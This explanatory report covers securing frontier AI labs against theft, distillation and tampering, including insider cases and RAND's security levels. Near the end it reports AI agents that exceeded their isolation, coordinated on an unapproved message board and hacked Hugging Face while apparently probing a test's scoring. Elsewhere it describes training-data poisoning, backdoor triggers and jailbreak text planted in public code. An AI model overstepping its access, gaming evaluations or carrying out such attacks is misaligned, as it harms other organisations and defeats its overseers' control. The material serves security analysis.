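# Government involvement in securing private AI labs, and the conflict with open release of powerful models

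## What secrets does an AI lab hold, and what does open release give away?

A few private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models but keep them on their own or their partners' servers. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France, publish models for anyone to download. The theft of a leading model by a hostile state could harm national security, and many writers on AI security argue that companies cannot prevent it without government standards, intelligence and staff vetting. Yet governments that want the labs secured often promote open models too. Where the two policies conflict depends on what a lab has that is worth stealing.

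### Making a frontier model

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) uses "frontier model" to mean a model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The three main ingredients of such a model are computing power ("compute"), data, and the algorithms that use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers combine these ingredients.

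The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers first gather and clean a vast collection of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Finally, developers build a product around the model by adding an interface, access to tools and often a filter that checks requests and answers for harmful content. The filter is separate from the model, so someone else who holds the weights can run the model without it.

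All this work produces a file of weights, which RAND estimated in 2024 took up terabytes of storage for a frontier model. RAND also cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### What a rival could take

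Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. RAND treats them as the main thing to protect because they embody everything that went into training. A rival would need chips, data and know-how to train equivalent weights, but a thief with a copy needs only enough compute to run the model and its architecture, the plan of the network before training. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model costs under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), though an agency that wanted to run thousands of copies day and night would still need a large stock of chips.

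Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better, or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the work on weights, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training. Examples are the transformer, which is the network design behind most leading models, and better methods of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. A last group makes the finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.

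Such know-how greatly reduces the compute a lab needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute required for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. On the same trend, a lab whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times the compute for the same result.

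Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few closely monitored servers, and theft is easier to notice because the file is several terabytes. An insight exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study pointed out that an idea as valuable as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

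Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in their consequences. Stolen weights work immediately but amount to one model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an adversary who learned how to train models with human feedback before the technique was published would have gained no model to deploy, but could have made each later generation of its own models more usable. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, though a thief without them might sell it to someone who has them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other labs find them independently.

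A rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without taking either the weights or the insights. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the method becomes a security problem when the teacher belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's account, the labs collected these exchanges by querying the models as customers do, without breaking into a server.

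Distillation has a limit that theft of weights lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because the student model needs an existing teacher. But it can spread existing abilities with little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and control of use

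These losses call for different defences, and much confusion about AI security comes from using one word for all of them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the three standard aims of information security to AI: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability means that the service keeps running. Companies lose revenue and customers when it fails, so they have good reason to keep it running without prompting from government. A developer that serves a model to outsiders also aims to control how they use it, which the three standard aims don't cover.

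Confidentiality means that nobody steals the weights or the insights. RAND's five security levels cover only confidentiality, and range from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the most capable states.

Integrity means that nobody tampers with the model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound software until a prompt contains a particular phrase, then start inserting vulnerabilities. Ordinary security tools can flag an altered line of code, but they are of little help here because the malicious behaviour is in the learned weights rather than in any line of code.

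An attacker can do this without stealing anything. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used as training data for its R1 model, and the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (mostly weights). They take this as a sign that a small number of documents might poison a model of any size. Frontier models are far larger than the ones tested, so the experiment suggests a risk to them but doesn't measure it.

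Control of use means the developer can see what people do with the model and stop them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or shut the model down. A distillation campaign defeats this aim but leaves the weights confidential. Theft of the weights defeats both aims, since the original developer cannot supervise a copy on somebody else's machines.

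A developer that controls how its model is used can also offer it to different users on different terms. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that had passed its verification programmes. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

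### What each form of release gives up

Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight release publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Several other arrangements fall between these two or outside them, and they differ in which aims they sacrifice.

| Form of release | Confidentiality | Integrity | Control of use |
|---|---|---|---|
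| Internal use only | Kept | Still needed | Kept; there are no outside users |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Kept for the weights | Still needed | Kept; the developer knows its users |
| Public service | Kept for the weights; abilities open to distillation | Still needed | Kept, though fraudulent accounts weaken it |
| Open weights | Given up for the weights; training methods and data can stay secret | Still needed; a hidden flaw reaches every copy | Given up |
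| Weights with training code and data | Given up for the weights, the methods and the data | Still needed; outsiders can help to check | Given up |

The top rows of the table simplify what happens in practice. More than one company can hold the weights of a "closed" model. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it shared the weights of its proprietary models with its partner Microsoft and with nobody else outside the company. Vetted access can also take a riskier form than the one in the table. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers of some very capable models could let credentialed researchers download the weights. Keeping the weights secret would then depend on every recipient protecting them.

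Releasing a model's weights is the big step, and a developer cannot undo it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on. They can also retrain the model for another purpose, strip out its safety training, connect it to other tools and redistribute the result without the developer's knowledge.

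Open release particularly weakens safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of closed frontier models rely on safety training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. Only the safety training is built into the weights, and users can undo it with further training. When Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4, it warned that protections running on its own service do not automatically carry over to copies that customers host themselves, and that those customers must build their own, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

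Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but somebody allegedly used them for military purposes. *Beyond the Binary* treats this as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. Any remaining oversight falls to other companies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) relies on the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them, which can still check who their customers are and watch for misuse.

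If anything, a developer who plans to release a model's weights has more need to protect the model's integrity. If somebody poisons the training data of a hosted model, the developer can repair the model and move every user to the new version at once. After an open-weight release, the developer can only publish a corrected file and hope that people switch, while the faulty one stays in use inside other companies' products. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues more generally that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible. Openness does help in that many more people can examine the weights for flaws, but they may miss a well-hidden backdoor.

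### Open weights, open source and open publication

News reports and politicians often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where it means users can read, run, change and share the source code. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) traces the idea to the free software movement of the 1980s. Weights are a poor equivalent of source code, because they let people use and modify a model without revealing how its maker produced it.

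The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, therefore asks for more in its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Young describes training data as a key element of the definition, though the text accepts a full description of data that the developer cannot share. Few releases come close to meeting the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required account of the data. Mozilla also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published a national model's weights, data and training code.

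This distinction matters for security because a company that releases only weights can keep much of its know-how secret, although experts may infer some of its methods from the weights. To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, a company must also disclose how it made the model.

Open publication means making research methods and results public, with or without the weights. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and rivals have built on it ever since. A lab can publish its methods and keep its models closed, or release a model and say almost nothing about how it was made. DeepSeek released R1's weights and also published a paper on its training method.

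RAND's 2024 work on protecting weights excluded models that developers had already made public, because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. The implications are less obvious when one company guards its model and another makes its own public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. As of 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. White House officials have said that they want both kinds of model to succeed, but in August 2026 people familiar with the administration's new voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release told CNN that it would cover only closed ones (*Open vs. closed*). A government can thus use its intelligence and vetting to help one company keep its model out of foreign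 hands, only for another company to publish a comparable model a few months later.

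## Who is trying to take these secrets, and what is known to have been lost?

The best-documented attempts to take secrets from American AI companies are two criminal cases, each against an engineer on the company's own staff. Both concern insider threat, the risk that a person with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. Much of the other public evidence consists of accusations by companies and warnings by officials, which do not have to meet a court's standard of proof.

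### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000 files, and at trial prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training models. The list of what he took does not include model weights.

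Meanwhile, Ding was looking for a way to use this knowledge in China. Rongshu, a start-up there, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look like he was at the office while he was in China.

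In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence on that point but left the trade-secret counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

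Timing may have affected the ruling, which, as Mint quotes it, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. He didn't apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023. In the application he offered to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to world standard, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The application is probably the clearest sign of a link to the Chinese state, but it came months after he stopped uploading files.

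On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, well above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five Chinese entities. The executive can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they do not supply the evidence that Chhabria found missing. The theft is proved, subject to the appeal, but the claim that Ding stole for the Chinese government is still only an allegation.

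### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The company traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked there as an engineering lead, and dismissed him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he planned to plant more devices and had asked about meeting rooms, including their capacities and calendars, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Their complaint also describes an unattended bag that held his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

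Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers want a delay. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would be a poor tool for stealing weights, but it can capture talk about research and product plans. Participants in RAND's workshop feared that algorithmic insights would leak this way.

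The government's position on whether a foreign state was involved has shifted. When the arrest became public, Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as a Saudi national's attempt to steal sensitive communications and spoke of a serious threat to national security. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* describes an October court filing in which prosecutors wrote that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyer responded that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship in November. In the filing, prosecutors left the motive open, writing that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government,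 or both.

By late November prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The defence's motion quoted them more narrowly, as having found "no new evidence" for those theories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

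At the same hearing, prosecutors said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI. They said investigators had also found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineering lead might have such material for his work, so finding it there doesn't prove theft. Prosecutors have objected to any suggestion that their investigation is over. So far they have not shown that any state sponsored him.

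### Copying a model by using it

Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation involving 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per fraudulent account. At that volume, many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers.

The number of exchanges alone does not show how much Anthropic lost or how much the labs gained. Measuring the gain would require comparing a lab's model with the same model trained without Claude's answers, and only the lab could run that comparison. Anthropic also had to infer who was behind the accounts, and outsiders can't check that inference without the company's records.

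In June 2026, members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had also targeted Anthropic in this way. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told them that distillation allowed Chinese firms to "leapfrog" years of costly research, according to *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. "Leapfrog" is too strong, since distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot by itself put it ahead.

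Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, had argued before the same committee in April that China is short of capital, talent and semiconductors, and must therefore increasingly compete by illegitimate means. If he is right about the shortages, the accusations are more plausible, but a motive is not evidence against any particular company. China has repeatedly denied stealing American intellectual property, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*, but this general denial does not address Anthropic's figures. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that others at the June hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

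Distillation also connects theft with open release. If a lab distils a closed model and then publishes the student model's weights, it passes on some of the closed model's abilities to people who could never have run the fraudulent accounts themselves. At another House hearing that month, the subcommittee chairman, Andy Ogles, listed both "adversarial distillation" and China's open-weight strategy as national security risks (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, transcript).

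Outsiders can also use a restricted model without copying it. News reports in April 2026 described unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was then offering only to selected organisations. Ogles told his hearing that the developer of the most advanced cyber-capable model had judged it too dangerous for public release and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies, a description that fits Mythos. Each of these partners gives intruders another possible way in. But an intruder who can only query a hosted model does not hold its weights, and loses access when the developer closes the account. Such access is serious when the model has strong hacking abilities, but it is much easier to remedy than the theft of the weights.

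### What officials say about foreign spies

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The hearing covered the full range of threats to the country 25 years after the attacks of September 2001. Seth Jones, a national security expert, said that Chinese intelligence agencies were collecting extensively inside the United States and had signals intelligence platforms in Cuba. Benjamin Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said that private companies largely drive the technology, which leaves the government less able to understand or shape it. He added that attackers had already used AI for automated cyberespionage. In IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn*,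 the witnesses describe what adversaries want and can do, but none of them names an AI lab that has lost secrets.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026. After its first meeting that month, he told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities" that AI companies and the government must guard against. He pointed to the OpenAI case as a sign of how far some people would go to displace the United States as the leader in AI, but he did not say that a state was behind it, as Asianet Newsable noted. In the same interview, he warned that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes once developers release them.

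Clayton may know of classified cases, so his word is some evidence. But outsiders can't tell how much of what he says rests on secret evidence and how much on publicly reported cases.

In 2024, the security company Proofpoint gave a more specific account of an outside attack. The attackers wrote to AI experts at one American company, posing as users having trouble with an AI tool, and attached a file containing malware. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) described the campaign as unusually precise. Proofpoint did not name the company, so outsiders can't find out what, if anything, it lost.

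### AI agents as insiders

Labs now also run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these tasks require access to the lab's code, data or computing clusters. An agent with that access could do the kind of damage an employee could, either because an attacker has subverted it or because it does its task in a way nobody intended.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Mint reported. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

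In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own barriers failed before Hugging Face's did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This doesn't establish that the agents could have reached OpenAI's weights, but it suggests that a lab may be slow to notice what its agents are doing. An agent that copied a single file would be much harder to notice than several hundred agents attacking another company.

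The agents in this incident also differed from typical insiders. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. No foreign government had recruited them, and background checks on OpenAI's staff would not have stopped them.

### Why the true rate of theft is unknown

No one has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's full weights in any of these cases, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A theft becomes public only if the victim or an intelligence agency notices it and someone then discloses it. If, for illustration, companies noticed one theft in five and half of those became public, there would be ten thefts for every one publicly known. Nobody outside the companies and agencies knows either fraction, and people inside them can't count the thefts they have missed.

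Theft of information is hard to notice because the owner still has the original. Ding uploaded files for almost a year, and prosecutors first indicted him 22 months after he began. He was not careful. Chhabria described the theft in August as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but later, at sentencing, called it "systematic" and "brazen". Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" in China and was more blatant than the people in other cases. A trained intelligence service could presumably stay hidden for longer because it would not advertise for investors.

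Criminal cases also over-represent insiders, because prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest. Ding and Alfozan both lived in the United States. A hacker working for a foreign government from inside that country is unlikely to stand trial.

Even when prosecutors can bring a suspect to court, they may be unable to prove theft. The Justice Department pursued a group of Chinese steel companies for 15 years over secrets they had allegedly stolen from the chemical company DuPont, then dropped the case a few days into the trial, as reported in Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Investigators can also suspect the wrong people. Under the first Trump administration's "China Initiative", prosecutors charged a series of American academics of Chinese origin, and most of those cases failed.

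The people who report thefts have their own interests. A company that has lost its weights might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. It has less reason to hide distillation, since the accusation makes a competitor's model look like a copy and may persuade the government to act against it. Security vendors sell protection against the attacks they publicise. Intelligence agencies hide what they know to protect their sources, but they also need Congress to fund their work against foreign spies.

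Official announcements tend to come at the moment of arrest or conviction, when the government's version has met the least opposition. After Ding's conviction, an FBI official hailed it as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but less than seven months later the judge threw those charges out. News of a correction spreads more slowly than the original announcement. Mint, in an article published after the October arrest at OpenAI, still described Ding's conviction as one for stealing trade secrets "to benefit China".

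## What would it take to keep a model from a hostile state?

Nobody knows how often thieves succeed, so the people who plan a lab's security have to start from what attackers can do. Much of their vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. Before the report came out, at least one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

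RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or steps that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it entirely. The other five are AI-specific attacks, unusual routes to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting, planting or coercing people). The list also includes distillation, because RAND counted mimicking a model as well as stealing its weights.

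Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone leaves a spare copy on a badly protected server.

RAND then estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (least feasible) to 5. The score reflects the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two strongest. RAND used these scores to sort defences into levels, placing each defence in the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 on the attack it counters.

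A state can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

The experts agreed far more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. RAND thought its scores might be too low, especially for states. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cost estimates can also mislead, because once an agency has paid to develop a way into a common piece of software, using it against one more target costs relatively little.

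### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND calls the classes of attacker OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity", and designed each security level to stop the class with the same number.

SL1 should stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random. At this level, a company requires a second proof of identity at login, keeps a log of who opens sensitive files and updates its software fairly often. Much of this protection comes with an ordinary commercial cloud service.

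SL2 should stop most professional hackers who look for easy targets or make only a moderate effort. A company at SL2 keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them whenever it moves them, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders such as Google engineer Linwei Ding, though RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

SL3 covers insiders as well as cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and industrial spies. RAND grouped these very different attackers because defending against them takes a similar level of investment. At this level, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also reduces the number of people with any access to the weights.

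SL4 should stop the standard operations of the world's leading intelligence agencies, which can each mount more than 100 of them a year. At this level a lab no longer relies on software alone at critical points, so hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The lab also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The security team must be able to find unknown software flaws and have experience dealing with intelligence agencies.

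SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. When the weights are not in production use, a lab keeps them on a network isolated from the outside world, with protection equivalent to the US government's for top secret material. The lab also puts security ahead of keeping the service running. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels, which "can likely thwart" their attackers, while SL5 could "plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community.

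The number of independent layers of defence grows from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Extra layers help only if they fail separately, since eight layers that one bribed administrator could switch off would in effect be a single layer.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposed addressing this second dispute with better interfaces, which would let more people use the weights without being able to copy them.

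The scale also assumes that the hostile state is foreign and works in secret. A lab would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its power against domestic companies. RAND later used the same five classes of attacker in its separate scale for algorithmic insights.

### From a guide to a standard

RAND did not offer its 2024 lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Later projects have turned to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a general requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, the control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands, which each organisation chooses. An AI lab could choose any command that copies or decrypts weights.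 An "overlay" is a document that fills in such blanks and adds guidance for a particular setting.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue, which a lab could introduce step by step within six to 12 months. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 list has a similar number, 30, once the eight that only the strongest attackers could feasibly use are removed. A lab that put all 262 controls in place would have a defence against organised crime and its own staff, but not one designed to stop a determined state.

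NIST has planned AI overlays of its own. Digital Health Insights lists five: for generative AI, predictive AI, single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, and the practices of AI developers. NIST does not require anyone to use them. None is specifically about the data centres where labs train frontier models.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared those data centres with the assumptions behind SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and several other standards. It found the standards sound for the ordinary data centres they were meant for, but identified six gaps where AI training is different.

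Conventional security inspects traffic where it enters and leaves a building. The most basic gap is that thousands of chips in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data over internal links that have no equivalent inspection points. Monitoring tools made for office networks may be unable to keep up with this traffic. If a monitor does raise an alarm, the operator has to decide whether to halt the cluster and leave expensive chips idle.

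Existing standards also do too little to control access to checkpoints, the portable copies of a half-trained model that a lab saves so it can resume training after a fault. The systems that administer the machines are another weak point, because an intruder who controls them can spread through a whole cluster. Buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make AI hardware and its built-in software. Outside classified sites, standards seldom deal adequately with the signals that leak from electronic equipment, which a capable state can pick up and read.

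Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for training clusters. Labs should protect checkpoint storage as strongly as their most sensitive systems. They also need a shared vocabulary for incidents such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run, because companies can't easily compare or report incidents without agreed names for them.

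### Why SL5 has to start years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay for the top of the scale, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. The project's participants include AI labs, chip providers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The overlay is meant to counter an operation equivalent to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that a state has built up over decades.

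RAND's 2024 definition of SL5 covered the confidentiality of weights. In this draft, Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect a lab's research and software, the data that goes into its models and the answers that come out, and they cover integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. A lab could therefore meet RAND's definition and still fall short of the new one.

The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it doesn't expect every lab to adopt it now. A switch that fast is possible only if the buildings, chips and staff are already in place when a lab decides, so the draft concentrates on whatever takes longest to prepare.

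The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless safety rules require them. Shielding stops electronic signals from escaping, and a separate power supply keeps eavesdroppers from learning anything from the current. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of a signal by a factor of ten billion. Designers should plan all this before construction, because adding it to a working data centre would presumably mean taking the chips out and rebuilding.

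People enter these "Red Zones" through a double door that requires more than an ID card, so lending a badge to a colleague, as prosecutors alleged Ding did, would not work. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. That rule would keep out a recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room, but a meeting room with no link to the protected network might not be in a Red Zone.

Chips take longer still, because the maker must settle their security features before sending the design to the factory. By the time the chips are on sale, a lab can no longer influence those features. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip that can prove its identity, run only approved code and stop the host computer from reading its memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly rely on the host's processor for that protection, and commercial makers don't generally design for an attacker who can physically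 tamper with the hardware. Even if a chip runs only approved code, somebody might combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Staff are the remaining long-term problem. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by their access to models and critical systems. Everyone completes a long disclosure form based on the one for US security clearances. Candidates for the top two tiers also have interviews and name people the company can question about them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Staff in senior tiers must report foreign contacts and travel, and those in the top tier accept restrictions on later employment. A company needs time to build such a programme, partly because some US states, including California and Illinois, limit how closely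 employers may monitor people. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a hostile state unless the government helps.

Even this schedule may be too slow. They are mainly concerned with a lab that has almost automated its own AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, the model most in need of SL5 could exist before any lab can provide it.

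### One weight file at SL3 and at SL5

The difference between the levels is easier to see by following a single file of weights from training to use.

During training, the cluster repeatedly saves the model as checkpoints. At SL3 the lab may still use a cloud, provided that the network is secure. It keeps the code that touches the weights simple, relies on as little outside software as possible, and watches for unusual behaviour. At SL5, training takes place in a "Weight Enclave", a sealed part of an already isolated network. Researchers have to write code elsewhere, test it and have it cryptographically signed before it can run there. Training data arrives through a separate staging area, where software and people search it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's work, so SL5 is better at keeping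 a model secret than at guaranteeing that nobody has poisoned it.

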